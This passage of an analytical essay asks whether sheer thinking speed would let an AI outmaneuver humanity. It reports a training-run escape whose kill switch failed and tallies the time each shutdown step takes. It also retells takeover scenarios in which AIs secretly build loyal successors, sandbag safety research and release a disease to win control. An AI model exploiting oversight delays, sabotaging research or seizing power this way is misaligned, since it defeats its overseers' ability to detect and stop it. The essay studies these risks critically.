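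These systems show that a machine can beat skilled people at close to human reaction speed. They are poor evidence about speed alone because their ability came from an enormous amount of practice. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and played the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of Dota. This was possible because the game can run faster than normal and in many copies at once, but a mind practicing against real governments would have to wait for them to respond.

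### Games that don't wait

Language models have the opposite problem in such games, because they usually think too slowly. In a small test in 2024, one researcher had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, play a text version of StarCraft II with different delays added to its replies. The model normally took about 6.2 seconds to answer. It won all ten games without any added delay, and all ten with a delay of 100%, which doubled its response time. It won nine games out of ten with a delay of 200%, seven with 300% and two with 400%. With a delay of 500%, when each answer took about 37 seconds, it lost all ten.

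The opponent was the simple program that comes with the game, on its easiest setting. The same model won every game when its answers came sooner, so the delay clearly caused the defeats. The researcher concluded that speed is sometimes all you need, since the model's decisions seemed sensible even with the delay. That is a little generous, because in one losing game the model had 12,120 minerals (the game's money) unspent and an army made up entirely of workers.

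Gwern objected that the test probably made slow players look weaker than they are. The model had never learned to play at a handicap, so it kept playing as if it could respond quickly. A good slow player would build defenses that fire without orders and concentrate on the economy and long-range strategy. Gwern also warned that people might wrongly conclude from such tests that slowing an AI down makes it safe. He suggested training agents at many speed ratios in a much simpler game, such as a continuous version of Pong. The researcher answered that a model able to reason might realize on its own that it was too slow and change its strategy.

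Later work supports Gwern's point about training. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), language-model agents do badly even in simple live environments because they train in environments that pause until they act. Its remedy is to start an agent in a slow version of the environment and gradually increase the time pressure.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, October 2026) is a cleaner test of speed alone. It uses 100 small visual games whose clocks the researchers could slow or stop. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a rotating keyboard. The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games at different speeds without changing the model, so slowing a game by a factor of 64 had about the same effect as making the model 64 times faster.

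| Speed of the game | Astra, low effort | Astra, very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | Not reported | 17% |
| 16 times slower | Not reported | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

*Share of the 100 games that GPT-6 Astra solved, from Aggarwal and Welleck.*

Unlike in chess, the gains don't shrink with every doubling. Slowing the games by a factor of 16 instead of 4 adds 31 percentage points to Astra's score, much more than the steps before and after. An answer in these games is often useless unless it arrives before the scene changes, and once it does, extra speed matters less. Customers can run Astra at up to eight times its standard speed. If writing the answer accounts for the whole delay, the table suggests this would raise its score from 9% to between 17% and 48%.

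Reasoning for longer hardly helps at normal speed, because the better answer comes later. When the game waits for an answer, the same extra effort adds 17 points. Astra still fails a quarter of the games with unlimited time, so speed isn't its only weakness. One of the researchers tried 20 of the games and solved nine, in an average of 2.2 minutes each, while Astra spent 7.2 minutes per game. The leading models write far faster than a person types, but their k for catching a moving key is well below 1.

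A more capable model can even lose to a less capable one that decides faster. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per decision, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused while the models decided. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.51. In a game of Snake, one model correctly decided to turn left, but the decision took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had moved down a row by the time it turned, and the turn killed it.

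Jev's low score shows that answers have to be good as well as quick. None of the models Pan and colleagues tested without extra instructions averaged more than 17 points. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a different set of games and web tasks. In that study, Jev answered in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks on all three attempts, while the slower GPT-6 Astra completed 36%.

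Tang and colleagues also compared the models with people. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People won 72% of the games, and the best model won about 32%. On the web tasks, such as winning an auction without exceeding a spending limit, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%. Tang and colleagues think people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules, which the models read quickly. Even within this one set of tasks, which side was faster depended on whether success required acting quickly or reading quickly.

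The value of a small lead in speed varies just as widely. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) reports that agents in the fighting game Street Fighter consistently beat slower opponents when they responded 20% sooner. The StarCraft model took twice as long as usual to respond and still won every game, probably because its opponent was too weak to exploit the delay.

### What slow play can achieve

People also often cite tool-assisted speedruns to argue for the advantage of speed. A player runs a video game in slow motion, or one frame at a time, to finish it in as little game time as possible, then plays the recording back at normal speed. If the game shows 60 frames a second and the player spends a minute on each frame, the speedup factor is 3,600, and a ten-minute run takes 600 hours to make.

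The recordings look superhuman, though the players are ordinary people. The players use strategies that nobody would try at full speed, including glitches that require exact timing. In *Super Mario 64*, for example, they build up enormous speed by jumping backwards. This suggests that a fast mind might find methods that are more than sped-up versions of ordinary human ones.

But the players have advantages besides time. They can save the game before a difficult jump and try again if they miss it. Suppose a run needs ten tricks in a row, each of which works one time in ten. A player who saves after every success needs about 100 tries, while a player who gets only one attempt at the whole sequence has a one in ten billion chance of success. Players also know the game extremely well, because thousands of people have explored it and found many of its glitches by accident.

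A fast mind could rehearse this way if it had its own copy of what it wanted to defeat, such as a piece of software, but it couldn't rewind a conversation with a suspicious official. A person with 3,600 times as long to think would surely make fewer mistakes in that conversation, but we can't tell from a speedrun how many fewer.

Extra time also helps only up to a point. Once Mario has jumped, the player can still steer him a little, but gravity determines when he lands. Slowing the game by 90% instead of 70% may not help in parts where the player has little to do.

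### Decision cycles in war

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, built a theory of war around the decision cycle. He divided the cycle into observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting, so it is usually called the *OODA loop*. If one side completes the loop faster, its opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. The opponent's responses fit the facts less and less well, and it becomes confused and may stop functioning as an organized force. Snake is a small example, since the right move for one position was fatal in the next.

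Boyd drew on air combat in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb faster and fly higher than the American F-86, but F-86 pilots had a better view and hydraulic controls that let them switch quickly between maneuvers. Boyd thought these quick changes explained much of the American success. In a dogfight, E and H are each at most a few seconds, so a small advantage in either can decide who gets behind whom.

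However, the comparison doesn't isolate speed. Many of the American pilots had more training and combat experience than their opponents, and later estimates of their success are much lower than the wartime claims. Boyd's extension of the theory to armies has met stronger criticism. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd relied on misleading accounts by German generals of how they had fought the Second World War. Other critics object that a large army doesn't have a single loop, since thousands of people make decisions at different rates. Acting quickly on a wrong idea of the situation also only produces mistakes sooner. Boyd would have agreed, because he considered orientation the most important part of the cycle.

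A slow opponent can also refuse to act at the faster side's pace. Napoleon reached Moscow in September 1812 and waited five weeks for the Tsar to offer terms. The Tsar didn't reply, and with winter coming, the French had to leave. The Russians had enough territory to lose much of it and keep fighting. Speed is much less of an advantage against an opponent who can survive early losses.

Machines have already taken over some military decisions in which E is a few seconds. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sea-skimming missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. Research on wider use of such weapons mostly concerns accidents. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A fast weapon may win the exchange of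 fire but remove the pause in which somebody might have noticed that the other side didn't want a war. A longer campaign still depends on fuel, ammunition and repairs, and faster weapons don't make these arrive any sooner.

### Intruders and defenders

Computer networks come closer than most battlefields to the top row of the table, because commands take effect almost at once and defenders often take a long time to notice them. The 2025 *Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike found that criminals who had broken into one computer took an average of 48 minutes to start moving to others. The fastest took 51 seconds. *M-Trends 2025*, from the security company Mandiant, reported that a typical intrusion lasted 11 days before anyone discovered it, about 330 times as long as that 48-minute average.

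Nearly all of that delay is D, the time people take to notice, rather than H. Thinking faster wouldn't help a defender who hasn't noticed the intrusion. It wouldn't have helped many of the intruders much either, because they already had more time than they needed.

Defenders can also use fast machines, so a fast mind may not face unaided people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI helps defenders find weaknesses and detect intrusions at a previously impossible scale. It adds that the same abilities help attackers, and that defenders' current advantage may be temporary. If both sides have equally fast systems, neither gains an advantage from speed, and the result depends on factors such as how many weaknesses the network has and who finds them first.

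An incident at OpenAI shows how the delays add up when the intruder is a machine. On September 20, 2026, a research model in a supposedly offline training run sent a message to a chatbot on the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, which a person acknowledged three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

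### Answers prepared in advance

Astra's results in the visual games suggest that a slow side can compensate by thinking ahead of time and leaving the quick part to a much simpler program. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to write programs, its score at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%, though Astra itself was no faster. For the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the picture and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

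Instructions can serve the same purpose. Pan and colleagues had the slow GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's defeats between games and write rules for Jev, such as releasing the jump button before trying to jump again. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19 points, although GPT-6.1-sol took no part in the games. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) combined quick reactions with longer planning during play, which beat either method alone as the games got harder and faster.

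Institutions work like this too. For example, a store employee can stop a thief by following procedures the company wrote months before. For a fixed rule, H is only the time it takes to recognize that the rule applies.

OpenAI has since built a system of this kind for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the switch breaks down, so a model couldn't escape control by disabling it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the delay occurs because the servers briefly remember that a job has permission to run. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

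| Step | Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 50 | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alert | 15 minutes | 12.5 hours | 10 days |
| Person acknowledges it | 3 minutes | 2.5 hours | 2 days |
| Person stops the run by hand | 2.5 hours | 5 days | 104 days |
| Control Room stops output after a decision | 35 seconds | 29 minutes | 10 hours |

*The first three rows are from the September incident, and the last is the limit for the new system. Each row gives the time since the previous step, except the last.*

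With the new switch, the final step would have taken 35 seconds instead of two and a half hours. But people would still have needed 18 minutes to notice the problem and look at the alert, which is almost two weeks of subjective time at k = 1,000. Shortening the final step further would have saved at most 35 seconds.

OpenAI has therefore also tried to make stops automatic, so that nobody has to decide. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the November policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, sets guidelines for before and during a training run. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, one of them is that training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time. A slow or sleeping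 employee then causes an unnecessary pause instead of letting an escape continue for a long time.

The same guidelines put the slow work before a run starts. A team has to write down why the run is safe, another employee has to look for flaws in the argument, and any of the senior reviewers can veto the run. These people can take weeks if they need to, because the model isn't running yet.

Stopping a fast mind's output is an unusually strong response because it also stops the mind's thinking. If a halt takes 35 seconds to take effect, a model with k = 1,000 has about ten subjective hours to think before then and none afterward, as long as the switch controls every computer running a copy of the model.

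Prepared answers also go wrong. The automatic stop on September 20 was one, and it didn't work. Others are triggered by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British and an American plane, killing three people. The computers had misclassified the planes as missiles, and the crews had only seconds to check the classification. People can accept many false alarms when stopping does little harm, as with a training run, but not from a rule that launches weapons.

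A rule also needs a trigger that people can define in advance. "The model has reached the internet" is a fairly clear one, and OpenAI keeps using its own strongest models to look for ways around the barrier. A trigger for subtly bad advice is much harder to write. To stop Vinge's prisoner, an automatic alarm would have to detect the flaw in the advice before the masters did.

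## How could a fast mind turn thinking into power?

Vinge's prisoner escapes because the masters carry out its advice. A fast mind with only one adult's savings would similarly depend on others. It could plan almost anything, but it would need other people's labor, money and machines to carry out its plans. So the claim that speed would let a mind beat humanity can mean two things. In its direct form, thinking faster is itself enough to win, as it might be in a fencing match. In its indirect form, speed lets a mind acquire money, helpers, copies, greater ability or faster machines, which it then uses to win.

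Harris came close to the direct claim in his talk, but most other defenders argue for the indirect one, in which a fast mind first uses its speed to acquire other advantages. Bostrom uses "indirect reach" to mean that a fast mind could eventually produce a cleverer one. In Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions of copies earn money and rent more computers before they try anything else. The indirect claim is much easier to believe, but every acquisition takes calendar time, and most involve people who might become suspicious.

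### Earning money and hiring people

If a mind with k = 1,000 sold its 24,000 daily hours of thinking as remote work at $50 an hour, it would earn $1.2 million a day, or about $440 million a year. At k = 50, it would earn about $22 million a year. Both incomes are small compared with what the mind's likely opponents spend. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about how AI might develop, the fictional leading AI company spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. The mind with k = 1,000 would need about 90 years to earn that much this way.

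A fast mind would probably do better by starting companies, which can grow without using up its own time. But customers take days to approve work and weeks to pay for it, and employees work at human speed.

People would notice the business long before they saw it as a threat. Earning money is legal, and a successful new company doesn't usually alarm anyone. But banks, tax offices and large customers want to know whom they are dealing with, and each new employee is another person who may wonder what the work is for.

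### Persuading people

A fast mind can hold many conversations at once and prepare thoroughly for each. But holding more conversations helps less than it seems to, because each one risks exposure. If the mind talks to a thousand people at a time for 20 minutes each, and one in a hundred agrees to help, it gains 30 helpers an hour. But if one person in 10,000 reports the conversation to somebody who takes it seriously, there is an even chance of a report within about 7,000 conversations, or less than two and a half hours. Talking to more people at once would bring the first report sooner.

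Using the time to prepare looks more promising. At k = 1,000, the mind can spend almost six subjective weeks preparing for one call while an hour passes for the person it wants to convince. But trust usually depends on a record of good advice, and people have to wait to see whether the advice was good.

In *AI 2027*, a company is at first skeptical of its AI's strategic advice, but defers to it more as its short-term decisions turn out well. By the end of 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can consult a later system, Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that a machine could convince anybody of anything. Their Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics. They think the story would still make sense if it were no better at these than a typical corporate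 lobbyist.

That helps the case that speed alone would be enough, since a mind of ordinary ability could do a typical lobbyist's job. But people keep asking for Agent-5's advice in large part because it is better than any human expert's, and few officials would spend hours a day with a lobbyist who offered only quick answers.

### Copies and successors

Copying a program is quick, but each copy needs hardware to run on. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* team, explains in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the leading AI companies control most of the suitable chips, so an AI that escaped from one of them would have too little computing power to keep up with the systems still inside. The more computers it took over, the more likely somebody would be to notice and rally people against it. Lifland thinks escape makes most sense for an AI that expects to lose control anyway,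 for example because it can't determine what its successor will want.

In the story, the AI therefore stays at the company. Agent-4, the system before Agent-5, is assigned to design its own replacement and secretly designs one that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. This research is mostly thinking, so speed helps directly, although experiments still have to wait for computing power. Giving a successor the intended goals is also difficult, and people in the story fail at it. Lifland guesses that Agent-4 succeeds because it does at least a thousand times as much thinking about the problem as people do, adjusted for quality. He is unsure how much easier the problem would be for an AI than for people. A mind whose only advantage was speed might still be unable to trust its successor after subjective centuries of work.

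People would also have some chance of noticing a mind that took this route, because the work takes place on computers they own. They would need help, since people take several days to check one day of an earlier model's output. In *AI 2027*, an older AI finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that research badly. Other tests show it thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

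In this story, people detect the problem in time and make the wrong decision. A faster mind would have had more time to hide the evidence, but this one didn't need to hide all of it.

### Machines that act faster than people

Building robots or weapons takes factories, which are hard to hide. In the story, the factories have government approval, so there is no need to hide them. In 2028, the United States and China each set up special economic zones where AI plans the work and ordinary regulations don't apply. Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories are making a million robots a month, and most of their output goes into building more factories.

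Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this robot economy would double in size about once a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could trade with the human economy. The human economy takes about 20 years to double. They compare the robot economy with a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks, so the robot economy's doubling time could eventually fall well below a year.

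Growing from a million robots to eight billion, one for each person alive, takes about 13 doublings. That is 13 years at one doubling a year, or 13 months at one doubling a month. At k = 1,000, the 13 years would be 13,000 subjective years. Faster thinking helps only if it leads to robot designs that let the population double sooner, and testing those designs means building them.

Nobody knows how hard such designs are to find. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long development would take. This would be a good way to test the claim that a fast mind could soon have better machines than its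 opponents. Most claims about this route are still guesses about engineering that nobody has tried.

### Comparing two scenarios

The two best-known recent accounts of an AI takeover do not rely on a very large speedup. They are the race ending of *AI 2027* and the story of an AI named Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

*Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the video channel AI in Context, lists the changes the channel made in its simplified film of the story and includes passages from the book. In the book, Sable thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of words. It produces 100 vectors a second on each of 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours, more than a trillion in all. If each vector is worth one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think a trillion words.

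Most of the 14,000 years of thinking done in 16 hours comes from the number of GPUs rather than the speed of each one. Each of the 200,000 GPUs runs at 100 words a second, which is 30 times as fast as 200 words a minute, so k = 30. The book's general argument uses a speedup of 10,000, more than 300 times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares add that each vector might hold much more meaning than a word, which would raise the figure, but the story doesn't depend on it.

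*AI 2027* uses similar speeds. In March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues treat as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast. By September, it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that humans think 10 words a second, so Agent-3 thinks 300. At Erdil's rate of 20 words to 50 tokens, that is 750 tokens a second, the speed at which OpenAI already offers GPT-5.6 Sol. By this measure, Sable's k would be only 10.

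| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable, from AI in Context and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup factor (k) | 30 to 100 in 2027, about 200 in early 2028 | About 30 per GPU |
| Numbers | 200,000 to 400,000 copies | 200,000 GPUs with shared memories |
| Ability | Above every human AI researcher from September 2027 | Able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but holds back to avoid attention |
| Calendar time | Almost three years from Agent-4 to takeover | 16 hours for the first run, then as long as disease and construction take |
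| What people provide | Authority, factories and weapons | Computing power, in return for medical treatments |

*The figure of 200 comes from a line in the story about a century passing for Agent-5 in six months.*

Agent-3's huge workforce makes the company's progress in algorithms only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Agent-4 makes it 50 times as fast. But Agent-4 has only 50% more copies, and each runs only two-thirds faster, so the total amount of thinking is 2.5 times as large. Most of the improvement from 4 to 50 must therefore come from ability. Agent-3 is a brilliant programmer that still needs people to choose the experiments, while Agent-4 chooses them better than people do.

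The takeover also has to wait for construction, however fast the AI thinks. Agent-5 becomes superintelligent in December 2027 but waits until mid-2030 to get rid of people, which is about 500 subjective years at k = 200. When the interviewer on AXRP asked why it takes so long, Lifland said that the team doesn't feel strongly about the exact number, but that the AI has little to lose by waiting until it is sure it can survive without human workers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also says that the AI has to automate enough of the economy first.

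Both stories also depend on people helping the AI. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI in the Sable story explores many ways to gain power and chooses to release a disease that leaves people needing its help to find cures. People then give AI more computing power because they depend on the treatments it designs, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's review of the book. Sable has to make people depend on it, whereas the officials in *AI 2027* mostly want to use the AI already.

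Without the copies and the extra ability, each scenario would involve only one ordinary mind thinking tens of times faster than a person, or at most about 200 times faster. Existing services offer roughly those speeds for many kinds of work. The scenarios may still be plausible warnings about AI, but they are weak evidence that speed alone would be enough to outmaneuver humanity.

### What the forecasters have changed

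The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts several times. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo's median date for AI better than top experts at almost everything was 2028 when the scenario came out and later moved to 2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. Kokotajlo had already moved up his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

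The largest revision came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They say they wrote the update quickly and may have made errors.

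This makes the research part of the scenario look much more realistic. It isn't evidence that speed alone would be enough, because the leading models still write about as fast as their predecessors did. It also doesn't test the later part of the scenario, in which officials hand over authority and robots build factories.

Lifland has also changed his mind about the competition. The scenario has one company clearly in front, but he said on AXRP that a close race between several companies now looks more likely. In such a race, a rogue AI would face rivals that think as fast as it does, and people could use those rivals to look for it. But the companies would also have less time to stop and investigate a warning. He is unsure which effect would matter more.

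### Is thinking enough of an advantage?

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, doubts that being better at thinking gives anyone an overwhelming advantage. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that power also comes from money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and that an AI may not have much of these. She also notes that elephants don't rule gnats despite being far cleverer, that very intelligent people earn only somewhat more than average ones, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't especially powerful.

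Her examples concern intelligence, but the objection applies at least as well to speed. A fast mind of ordinary ability needs allies as much as anybody else, and it can win them only as fast as people come to trust it. But comparing people with each other may understate what such a mind could do, because people differ fairly little in how much they can think in a day, while a mind with k = 1,000 does as much thinking in one day as a working person does in twelve years. We have no examples of a difference that large. Some people do have several hundred times the average income, though, and they don't control everybody else, so even the $440 million a year would leave the mind far from controlling humanity.

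Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object on different grounds in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's abilities. They also see AI's performance on open-ended tasks falling further behind its performance on tasks with checkable answers. Most of politics is open-ended, so on their view the months in which Agent-5 wins over a government should be among the least believable parts of the story.

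Organizations can be slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that the American drug regulator has to announce meetings of its advisers at least 15 days beforehand. This may be partly why the meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. Fifteen days is 41 years of subjective time at k = 1,000.

But a takeover may not require most organizations to change. A company that wants to sell AI to every hospital has to wait for thousands of administrators, while Agent-4 needs only six votes on a committee of ten. The argument that organizations change slowly is therefore much stronger against the robot economy, which needs many businesses and local governments to cooperate, than against the capture of one company.

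### Pressure to hand over decisions

The usual reply is that organizations won't stay slow if their competitors speed up. Gwern argues that as software gets faster, the total time for a job shared by a person and a machine approaches the time the person needs. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for software and one for a person to review the result. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the software becomes 100 times as fast, the job takes about 65 minutes, 60 of them for the review. Removing the person now makes the job about 12 times as fast. A firm that kept its reviewer when the saving was small may then have to remove the reviewer to keep up with its competitors.

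Competitive pressure could put AIs in charge without any single person deciding that they should be. *AI 2027* relies heavily on this pressure. In its scenario, each country's AI tells its military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. Lifland expects people in companies and government who see colleagues getting more done with AI to feel that they have to use it too.

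People may make worse decisions when they have less time to deliberate. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes him to show what happens to decisions when technology speeds up and people don't. A government that shortens its deliberations to keep up with a rival might not have time to notice that its AI's advice is bad.

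However, the pressure to remove people depends on how slow the rest of the work is. If a construction job takes 90 days, an hour of human review adds less than 0.05% to it, and a competitor who skips the review gains almost nothing. The pressure is strongest where nothing else is slow, as in trading, defending computer networks or shooting down missiles. Competitors can also agree to keep human review, or a regulator can require it of all of them. In *AI 2027*, people also hand over slow decisions, such as which weapons to build and how to run an economy, partly because the AI gives better advice than they do, which takes more than speed.
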